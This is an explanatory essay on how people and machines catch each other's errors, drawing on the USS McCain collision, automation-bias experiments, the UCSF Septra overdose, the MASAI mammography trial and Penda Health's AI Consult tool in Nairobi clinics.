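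Nobody else on the bridge could fill the gap. Several of the sailors at the controls were on loan from another ship whose steering system was significantly different. The people responsible for training them did not know the system well enough either, and the most senior of them lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering between stations. The US Navy concluded that no one on the bridge watch, including the captain and his second in command, was properly trained to work the console when the steering failed. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer steering between stations.

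The throttle error shows that the bridge team lacked monitoring as well as knowledge. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which made the ship turn left faster. PassageMaker lists the finding that the bridge team was not monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders. Investigators who later visited a similar destroyer could see the propeller speed displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. Many people could therefore have noticed the mismatch without knowing why the throttles had separated.

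Fatigue also contributed, and the safety board found that the touch screen's design had made the errors more likely. Identifying the right button is also harder in the dark, in one of the world's busiest straits with a tanker a minute away, than after an investigation.

The ship had people on board who knew more about steering and engines, but they were not on the bridge. The navigator, the operations officer and the second in command had all recommended bringing in a specialised team for entering port before the ship reached the strait, which would have put a master helmsman and a qualified engineer at the controls. The captain scheduled this team for 0600, and the collision happened 36 minutes before then. The US Navy thought a collision would have been unlikely if he had taken the advice.

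The console had a limited number of modes, so somebody could have written down what each one did and made the crew practise, but there is no equivalent list for a language model. The other way to deal with a machine that people don't understand is to change it so that they have less to learn. After the accident the Navy decided to replace its destroyers' touch-screen controls with mechanical ones, Professional Mariner reported. A sailor can see at a glance, without taking a course, whether two side-by-side levers are in the same position.

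### Teaching people and machines about each other

In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) studied a task in which a person placed screws and a robot drilled them in. The two practised in a simulation where they could swap roles. Watching the person drill gave the robot information about the order in which that person liked to work, and the swap gave the person a better idea of what the robot would do next. In the comparison group, people trained the robot by telling it whether each action was good or bad.

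On the real task, the cross-trained pairs spent 71% more time moving at the same time, and the people spent 41% less time idle. Like the experiments on human teams, this shows better coordination but doesn't show whether either partner would catch the other's mistakes. The robot had also learned only one person's preferences in one short task, which is much less than knowing a colleague's job.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn about an AI system's errors by asking them to decide repeatedly whether to accept its recommendations. Participants were better at learning when to overrule the system if its errors followed a simple and consistent pattern. An AI system's usefulness to a team therefore depends on where it makes errors as well as how many it makes.

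Suppose a model reviews 100 prescriptions and gets ten wrong, all among the 20 for children. A nurse who has learned this pattern checks those 20 and catches nine of the errors. If the errors had been scattered at random across all 100, a nurse checking any 20 would have caught about two.

Now the supplier releases a better model. It makes only six errors, but they all involve adults with kidney disease. The nurse keeps checking the children's prescriptions, finds nothing wrong, and lets all six errors through. The model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but the number of errors reaching patients has gone from one to six. Bansal and colleagues warned about this in a 2019 companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. The problem is more serious now that companies replace their models every few months.

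Lindley and colleagues point out that such learning often goes one way, since the person learns about the machine while the machine keeps no model of the person. They mention two attempts to build such a model. Scheutz and colleagues (2017) gave robots explicit representations of a team's goals, roles and beliefs, and Seo and colleagues (2021) used people's actions in simulated healthcare to infer when team members understood the task differently. The second approach could help catch errors by revealing a misunderstanding before anyone has noticed it. But it needs a specification of the task in advance, and earlier efforts to put shared mental models into software mostly dealt with known teams in controlled settings.

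Language models have made a less formal method possible. The scientific team in Lindley's study used "question loops", in which the agent asked for information one question at a time before starting work. The answers gave the agent local facts, and the questions made people state assumptions they would otherwise have left out. On one occasion, three team members each gave a different answer to the same question and discovered a disagreement they hadn't known about.

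In the invented harbour example, a question loop might include a question about whether all the instruments were reading correctly, which would give the officer who knew about the depth sounder a reason to mention it. But someone has to think of that question, or the model has to generate it. The loop also doesn't teach people how the agent is likely to go wrong, so that half of the asymmetry remains.

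Lindley and colleagues propose that teams track whether their shared goals, plans and roles are still current, and rebuild a common understanding when a mistaken assumption would matter most. They distinguish a person's mental model from the data a machine holds. For practical purposes, they ask whether the two lead to actions that fit together. The proposal seems sensible, but they developed it from their three cases and have not yet tested it on others.

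Some people want more hands-on training. In interviews about AI teammates, 22 gamers favoured cross-training with them. Games are a low-risk place to try this, because a player who swaps roles with a teammate can lose only the match. But people can like training that does little for their performance.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* argues that most tasks in complex settings will go best if people and machines both contribute, because each will always know or notice some things about a developing situation that the other can't. That is a strong prediction about AI, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that each side now has some information the other lacks, which the evidence from the teams above supports. Whether sharing tasks would also catch serious errors is still unknown, since none of the work on mutual knowledge described here planted a dangerous error and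 counted how many teams stopped it.

### How people can lose their half

Someone who has done a job for years can check a machine that takes it over, but only while they keep the skill. Colonoscopy is a useful test case because the doctor and an AI system can look for suspicious growths at the same time, with the system marking them on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of a patient's colonoscopy determined whether it used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the change. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

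| | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If exposure to AI caused the whole drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. These are serious errors, and lack of training is not a good explanation for them because the doctors were experienced.

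But the study is observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 of these examinations in the three months after introducing AI, compared with 795 in the three months before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The last row of the table also fits poorly with the deskilling explanation. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, the rate with AI should have been higher than the old rate without it, but it was lower. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions differed in the later period.

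A change of habit also seems more likely than a loss of skill, because only three months had passed and the doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each growth may search the screen less actively when there is no box. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, although the distinction would matter little to a patient whose adenoma was missed. The study doesn't show how AI affects trainees, who might never develop the skill.

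Trainees are the larger worry, since juniors learn by doing the routine work that AI systems are often good at. If employers hire fewer of them, fewer people will later have first-hand knowledge of the work they supervise. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for a decline in such jobs in the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), using payroll records from the US company ADP. They found that since generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held up.

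They returned to the question in August 2026, and the causes remain in dispute. Interest rates rose sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies, which employ many young programmers, had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm and by leaving out technology companies, and the pattern remained. This makes AI a more plausible cause, but payroll records can't show why a manager didn't hire someone.

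The payroll data don't measure errors, so the link between fewer juniors and fewer caught errors is an inference. It holds only if the missing juniors would have stayed and become supervisors, employers find no other way to teach the same things, and supervisors who never did the junior job catch fewer serious errors than those who did. The observations on Navy ships make the last condition plausible, but the laboratory experiments on cross-training don't establish it.

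Any effect would also be slow to appear. If a firm takes ten years to turn a graduate into a senior reviewer, cutting its graduate intake by 13% this year won't reduce its number of reviewers until the mid-2030s. Even then, it could make up the shortfall by promoting a larger share of the graduates it did hire. The problem might also not show up in employment figures at all. A law firm might hire as many graduates as before but have an AI system write all the first drafts, so its future partners would have had much less practice at writing drafts and finding out what was wrong with them.

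## People checking what machines produce

A law partner who has written hundreds of drafts knows enough to find a mistake in one that a machine wrote, but may miss it by not looking very hard, because the last 50 drafts were fine. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong prompt, for example by turning a ship as the display recommends when the chart shows that the turn is unsafe. They make an omission error when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as a sandbank that set off no alarm.

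### How a helpful aid makes people miss things

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. It handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and recommended the wrong action for the other six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. Everything was on one screen.

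Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the six unannounced events (2.44 events), compared with 3% (0.18 events) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations, although the map or the gauges contradicted every one.

The aid still improved the students' overall scores:

| Average mistakes per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
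| On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| On the 12 events that it got wrong | 6.36 | 0.17 |
| On all 100 events | 11.33 | 16.32 |

The aid prevented about 11 mistakes on ordinary events and caused about six on the events it got wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, it reduced the total harm, but it increased the harm if a mistake it caused does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as one it prevented (11.18 ÷ 6.19). That could easily happen with a real machine, since the cases it handles worst may be unusual ones for which nobody has a routine.

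On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain these results very well. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the map and gauges. They answered that question afterwards, so some may have been excusing their errors. But their answers fit what seems to happen when two nurses check a dose and each relies on the other.

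### What a second person added

An obvious remedy is to have a second person watch too. In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring the screen and also worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong recommendations.

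Across individuals and pairs, the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations (54%). Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same conclusion in a 2000 journal article.

The experiment was large enough to rule out the benefit people might expect if they assumed that two people's misses are unrelated. If each person misses 31% of events, both would then miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Pairs would have missed about 0.6 events out of six instead of 1.85, and an experiment of this size would very probably have detected that difference. It could not rule out a small benefit, because if pairs had missed half an event fewer, it would have failed to detect the difference nearly three times in four.

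This result is hard to reconcile with the case for overlapping knowledge, because the co-pilots met nearly all of its conditions. They had trained on all the pilot's tasks, could see the same screen, and knew that the aid made mistakes. In the chain of probabilities, visibility and understanding were close to certain. Attention was probably the weak link, since the co-pilots had sums to do and the aid seemed to be monitoring the gauges for them. Both members of a pair also relied on the same aid, so they could both be misled when it gave no alert.

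The result may not generalize to other settings. The students were new to the task and lost nothing if they did badly. A co-pilot who noticed a problem also had to tell the pilot, who might have been too busy to respond before the gauge returned to normal ten seconds later.

Professional training does not seem to eliminate automation bias. NASA's Ames Research Center ran a companion study with two-pilot crews in a flight simulator, and Skitka reports that the bias persisted there too. The study did not include pilots flying alone, so it does not show how many errors the second pilot prevented.

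Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested accountability as another possible remedy, using pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The finding therefore doesn't show that an airline could produce the same behaviour by telling pilots they are accountable.

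### Failing to look, or looking and deciding wrongly

Someone who follows a machine's wrong recommendation may never have looked at the gauges, or may have seen that the readings contradicted it and trusted the machine anyway. The remedy depends on which happened. People who don't look need a reason to look or a display they can't miss, while people who look and still trust the machine need a better idea of how much to trust it.

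Skitka tried to separate the two by asking people to choose between conflicting sources. Seventy students imagined flying an airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer showed that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The reliability of the computer and the gauges varied across the choices, as did the distance to the nearest airport.

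Skitka scored a choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so as a group the students had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. This suggests the students in the simulator had followed bad recommendations because they didn't check, not because they weighed the evidence and preferred the machine.

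Some students leaned consistently towards the computer and others towards the gauges, and the two groups cancelled out in the average. The students also knew exactly how reliable each source was, which pilots and doctors rarely do, and they were in no danger of crashing. Even so, the result is encouraging, because it is probably easier to get people to look at a second source than to change how they weigh evidence.

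Researchers can't rely on people's own reports of whether they looked. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing signs that they would have expected with a problem but that weren't there.

### Thirty-nine pills

In 2013, a teenage boy went to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital for a colonoscopy and received about 39 times the right dose of Septra, an antibiotic. The overdose got past a physician, a pharmacist, a dispensing robot and a nurse. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF, built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he calls the hospital's computer system the best that money could buy.

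*Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), a book review, describes a medication error that began with a correction. A pharmacist told a trainee physician to change her order for a boy so that the dose would be 160 milligrams, the amount in one pill. She typed 160, but the dose box had kept the unit last used, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The system in effect ordered one pill for every kilogram the boy weighed, or 38½ pills.

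The computer then displayed an overdose warning to the physician, who clicked past it. The pharmacist also got a warning and clicked past it. In a video transcript, *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter says that doctors at UCSF received 30,000 alerts a month and pharmacists 160,000. At ten seconds each, the pharmacists' alerts alone would take about 444 hours a month.

A robot packed 39 pills for one child. *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (Perna, 2015) quotes Wachter as saying that a robot "told to do something crazy" doesn't object. A human pharmacist counting out that many pills would have had time to wonder whether the order was right.

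The pills then reached a nurse working on an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong* (2016) recounts that she thought the dose was large. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but instead scanned the barcode on the first pill. The scanner confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was on a research programme, and gave him the pills. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

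| | Relevant knowledge | What was in front of them | Why the previous step looked like confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | The right dose was 160 milligrams | The number 160, then an overdose warning | The pharmacist had just asked for 160 |
| Pharmacist | The right dose was 160 milligrams | The corrected order, then an overdose warning | The physician had made the change that the pharmacist requested |
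| Robot | None beyond the order | The order | It could not question an order |
| Nurse | The dose looked far too large | The pills, then a matching barcode | The order had come through a system with several safety checks |

(The reasons in the last column for the physician and the pharmacist are partly an inference from the order of events.)

The Hospitalist attributes the overdose essentially to everyone trusting the electronic record. That describes the nurse well but doesn't quite fit the physician and the pharmacist, who each dismissed a correct warning from the computer. They trusted how the computer processed the number but not its warning about the result. If they had followed the computer's prompts without thinking, as the students did in the simulator, the overdose might have stopped there.

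The nurse's mistake was closer to automation bias, although her reasoning was not foolish. If a physician and a pharmacist each independently stopped 90% of overdoses, only one in 100 would reach a nurse, and an odd-looking order that got that far would often have a good explanation. The boy also had a rare disease, and according to Salber his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills. The nurse didn't know that the two earlier checks had failed.

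The nurse was wrong to count the barcode scan as another check on the order. The scan compares the pill with the order, so it can show that a nurse has picked up the wrong drug but not that the order is wrong. Suppose that, before scanning, she thought the order was as likely to be wrong as right. A match was nearly certain in either case. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two probabilities of a match, which is about one, so the scan should have left her about as worried as before.

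A phone call to the pharmacist would have been a better check than the scan. Suppose a pharmacist who was asked directly about 39 pills would confirm a correct order 99% of the time and a mistaken one only 10% of the time. If the pharmacist confirmed the order, the odds that it was wrong would fall from even to about 1 to 10. If the order was wrong, the pharmacist would most likely say so and the boy would be safe. The call would have taken a few minutes, but on a busy ward, calling probably felt harder than scanning.

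More overlapping knowledge would have done little to help the physician or the pharmacist, who both knew the right dose. It might have helped the nurse, since someone who regularly gave Septra on that ward would have been less willing to accept a research programme as the explanation. But she already had the doubt that overlapping knowledge is supposed to produce, and a machine let her settle it easily without bothering a colleague.

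One case can't show how often this happens. Wachter has said he immediately recognised the overdose as a perfect illustration of his argument, so the case is unlikely to be typical. He also thinks patients are far safer with computers than without them, and everything that went wrong here is compatible with that view.

### When the machine writes in sentences

Students in the simulator could check a recommendation by moving their eyes a few inches. Checking a language model's output often takes much more work. Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise a 60-page medical record, and the summary leaves out an allergy to penicillin. Everything in the summary is true, so she can't find the mistake by reading it carefully. She would have to read the record, which is the job she was trying to avoid. Missing the allergy is an omission error in the same sense as missing a gauge.

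Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, brought together research on how people work with AI in medicine, journalism, defence and other fields. They describe people approving AI recommendations without checking them properly, often because the output is fluent, confident and seemingly objective. They also describe people rejecting an accurate system after seeing it fail once. Where several AI agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake can become the next one's input, which makes the error harder to trace. The Septra order went wrong in much the same way, although no AI was involved. Their synthesis is useful for identifying the risks, but it does not quantify any of them.

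To measure the harm from wrong advice, a trial needs a group that gets no advice as well as groups that get correct and wrong advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly on their own, 85% when a model gives them the correct answer, and 60% when it gives them a wrong one. A trial that compared only the two advised groups would find a difference of 25 percentage points, of which 10 are the benefit of correct advice and 15 are the harm from wrong advice.

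On these invented figures, the model would help on average if it was wrong in fewer than 40% of cases, because 10 × 0.6 equals 15 × 0.4. If it was wrong in 10%, doctors who used it would get 82.5% of cases right, compared with 75% without it. As with interception rates, the average doesn't show how serious the mistakes are, so trials also need to report which diagnoses people missed.

Such a trial shows that expertise protects against bad advice only if wrong advice lowers experts' accuracy less than novices'. Suppose experts fall from 90% to 75% and novices from 60% to 45%. The experts' higher score could be mistaken for protection, even though both groups lost 15 points.

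### Ways to restore the check

Telling people to check is easy but doesn't seem to help much. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka told one group of students that they could verify the aid's recommendations and another group that they must. A third group learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the students in each group also saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation.

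| Training | Wrong recommendations followed (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| Students could verify | 3.84 (64%) |
| Students must verify | 3.31 (55%) |
| Students learned about automation bias | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the explanation of automation bias clearly reduced commission errors, by about a third compared with the first group, though the students who received it still followed more than two in five of the wrong recommendations. The word on the screen had no effect, perhaps because it appeared with every recommendation and people stopped noticing it. The training seems worthwhile because it took only part of one session, but the students flew immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have remembered it a month later.

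None of the training reduced omission errors. This makes sense, because people can check a recommendation when it appears, but they have no such cue when the aid misses a problem. To catch those problems, they would have to watch the gauges all the time, which would leave little point in having the aid.

The engine scenario suggests that people judge well when the machine's answer and the evidence against it are equally easy to see, so designers could put the evidence next to the answer. The hospital's order screen, for example, could have displayed "38½ pills" in large type beside the number of pills in a normal dose. In a summary of a medical record, each statement could link to the page that supports it, although this wouldn't help readers notice an allergy that the summary left out.

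Ahmed and colleagues point out that detailed explanations of an AI system's output can overwhelm people and make them rely on it more. A doctor who has to read three paragraphs about why the model chose a dose has more to check, and all of it comes from the model she is supposed to be checking. Evidence, such as a number she can compare with something else, is usually more useful than an explanation.

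**Judging first.** People can also record their own answer before they see the machine's, much as two nurses do in an independent double-check. If the answers differ, the disagreement is visible and somebody has to resolve it. The person may still give in to the machine, and won't catch a mistake that both have made.

The main drawback of having reviewers answer before they see the machine's answer is the extra time. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 cases, of which the machine gets five wrong. With the machine's answer in view, the reviewer spends two minutes per case and catches two of the errors. Answering first takes six minutes per case and catches four. That is 400 extra minutes for two more errors, or 200 minutes each. If the reviewer answers first only in the 20 riskiest cases, and those contain three of the five errors, the extra time falls to 80 minutes. The reviewer can then expect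 to catch about 1.2 more errors, which works out to about 67 minutes each. Like independent double-checks, this method is therefore best kept for the riskier cases.

**Seeded errors.** An organisation can plant mistakes in the machine's output and see whether reviewers find them. If real errors turn up once in 500 outputs, a reviewer may go for weeks without seeing one and stop expecting any. If the organisation also plants one error in every 50 outputs, the reviewer will see an error about once in 45 and have much more reason to keep looking.

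Seeding also measures how well reviewers catch serious errors, as it would in an experiment on cross-training. If reviewers find 35 out of 50 planted errors, they are catching about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. That figure applies only to the kinds of error that were planted, and a hospital would probably not have thought to include a dose box that changed its units. Seeding also creates a serious risk that a planted error will reach a patient, so someone must make sure that none does.

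Changing the machine to prevent an error may be better than training people to find it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy report from Georgetown University, recommends keeping designs consistent and clearly telling existing users when something departs from them. A dose box whose unit depends on what somebody last typed is an example of what to avoid. Wachter admires Boeing, which had pilots spend thousands of hours testing the 777's cockpit computer while its engineers sat behind them and watched. Testing on that scale is expensive, but a few hours of watching tired doctors enter children's doses might have been enough to reveal the problem with the dose box.

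Wachter also wants hospitals to review their alerts and remove those that people always dismiss, because each unnecessary alert makes people less likely to read the next one. He suggests combining information from different machines as well. When a child in intensive care brushes their teeth, the heart monitor may register 200 beats a minute and set off an alarm, even though the child's blood pressure hasn't changed. A system that compared the two readings could detect that the combination was physiologically impossible and not sound the alarm.

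Removing alerts is also risky, because the physician and the pharmacist both dismissed the one that mattered. If their colleagues usually dismissed overdose alerts too, a rule based only on how often alerts are dismissed might have removed it. The hospital should also consider how large the error would be. An order for 39 times the right dose should look nothing like an order that is 5% too high, and perhaps the system should not send it to the robot until someone has telephoned the ward.

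## AI systems checking what people do

An AI system can check a person's work with only part of that person's knowledge. Software that reads mammograms can't examine a patient or plan her treatment, but it can mark a shadow that a radiologist has overlooked.

When intercepting errors, a machine's clear advantage is attention, because it runs on every case and works the same way at any hour. It has no such advantage in the other steps, because it can use only the information it receives, it may not recognise the error, and somebody still has to act on its warning.

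### A second reader for mammograms

Breast screening is a good place to use AI to check images. Radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, which both have randomised trials.

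In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, so their work overlaps almost completely. The MASAI trial tested whether software could take over much of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. About 90% of examinations in this group therefore went to a single radiologist.

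The trial's main outcome, interval cancer, is close to a count of missed breast cancers, which almost anyone would consider serious errors. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. The trial's leader explains in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that these cancers tend to be more aggressive. Some are not reading errors, because they were invisible at the time of screening.

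*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
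| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| – invasive | 75 | 89 |
| – large | 38 | 48 |
| – aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a normal result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. It led to 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it narrowly met the standard. This is good evidence that software can replace most second readings without letting many more dangerous cancers through, but much weaker evidence that it lets fewer through. The differences in large and aggressive cancers are encouraging, but they could easily be due to chance.

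With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If both figures are right, only about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light within two years. The rest would either have come to light later, in which case finding them early may be very valuable, or never have caused any trouble. All of these detections raise sensitivity, which makes the increase hard to interpret. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed the same.

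More reassuringly, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer were called back for tests in each of the trial's groups, so the extra detections did not come from recalling women indiscriminately. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

In MASAI, the software both advised the radiologists and decided how many of them would look at each mammogram. Other studies have separated these roles. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD, in which replacing one of two radiologists with software increased the number of cancers found by 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), and with a Korean study in which software helped a single reader find about 14% more. The review gives a pooled figure for the three but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

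ScreenTrustCAD also tested software purely as a check on people. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than ordinary double reading. It is easier for software to do well as an added reader than as a replacement for a radiologist, but adding it doesn't save radiologists any time.

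Routine programmes in Denmark and Germany have reported similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. For Germany, it gives rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither programme assigned women to AI at random, so these figures are weaker evidence than their size might suggest.

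The software could apparently flag many of the cancers that radiologists miss, but radiologists may not find them easily even with its help. In Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. But if one woman in ten gets that score, as in MASAI, fewer than one in 100 of those women will have an interval cancer. A radiologist who looks again at all of their mammograms still has to identify the few that show signs of one. A newer version of the software gave the highest score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but not to more of those they had missed.

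### A safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried using a language model to check almost everything a clinician decides during a visit, a broader task than reading mammograms. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. These officers treat everything from coughs to heart failure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

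Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, whenever the officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks moderate concerns that the officer can choose to read. A red alert, for a likely or severe harm, interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but doesn't have to change anything. Penda included Kenyan guidelines and its own working practices in the model's instructions, so the tool draws on some local knowledge as well as textbook medicine. Its horizon of observation is still very narrow, because its only information about the patient is what the officer types.

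*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits after Penda gave the AI tool to about half of its clinicians. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

OpenAI funded this study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the reviewing physicians. Several authors also worked at the company. These ties don't make the results wrong, and hiding the group assignment from reviewers was a real safeguard, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in a good result for its own model.

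The reviewers also had high standards. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Combined with the relative reductions, this implies that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. Most of these errors can't have been serious, since only about 4% of Penda's patients in either group said on a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better. The small difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

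In a later randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and followed their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The tool might have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one more, so a large benefit is unlikely.

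The notes again looked better with AI Consult. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits from the trial were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the officer had used it. This could reflect an improvement in care that two weeks was too short to reveal. But both groups of reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down, and a tool that flags incomplete notes will tend to make notes more complete. For example, a clinician who always asked about allergies might now also record the answer, which improves the notes but doesn't catch an error.

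The tool may still catch serious errors now and then. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day she would have sent home an infant with a suspected heart defect, but that AI Consult made her look again. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery.

This is the kind of error it matters most to catch. We have a believable account of one such catch, but the trial was far too small to show how often they happen. Only 31 of the patients analysed died or went to hospital, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu's team cites an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

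Planted errors avoid this problem. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety in 16 clinical specialties*, Ong and colleagues (2025) planted prescribing errors in written cases and scored those that could cause serious harm separately. Pharmacists working with a language model detected the potentially serious errors more accurately than pharmacists working alone, which directly answers the question about severity. However, the setting was easier than a ward, since the cases were on paper and the pharmacists knew they were looking for mistakes.

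### False alarms and ignored alarms

A good checker can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a machine checks 1,000 prescriptions, and ten are dangerous. It flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 4% of the other 990, or about 40. Fewer than one in five of its roughly 49 alerts are correct.

If each alert takes a minute to check, the hospital can stop nine dangerous prescriptions with 49 minutes of work, which is an excellent use of time. But staff who get used to false alarms, as in the case of the 39 pills, may click past 80% of alerts, and would then stop only about two of the nine.

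Penda quickly found that clinicians began to ignore alerts when it set the threshold for them too low. One early version kept flagging the patient's history as incomplete. Korom and colleagues admit that these alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how the clinics worked. In another version, closing one red alert triggered a new check of the clinician's unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert, and so on.

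Even the final version interrupted clinicians often. At first, 45% of visits in the AI group produced a red alert. By the end of the study 35% did, which would be 21 visits a day in a clinic that sees 60 patients. The drop suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. But some red alerts were for basic omissions that usually do no harm, such as missing vital signs, and a clinician who sees a red alert in about a third of visits may not take it as a sign of danger.

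Clinicians also ignored many good alerts. During the first month, those who could see the red alerts left them unresolved only slightly less often than clinicians in the other group, for whom the tool ran invisibly. In response, Penda coached clinicians and told each one how they compared with their colleagues. The rate of unresolved alerts then fell substantially.

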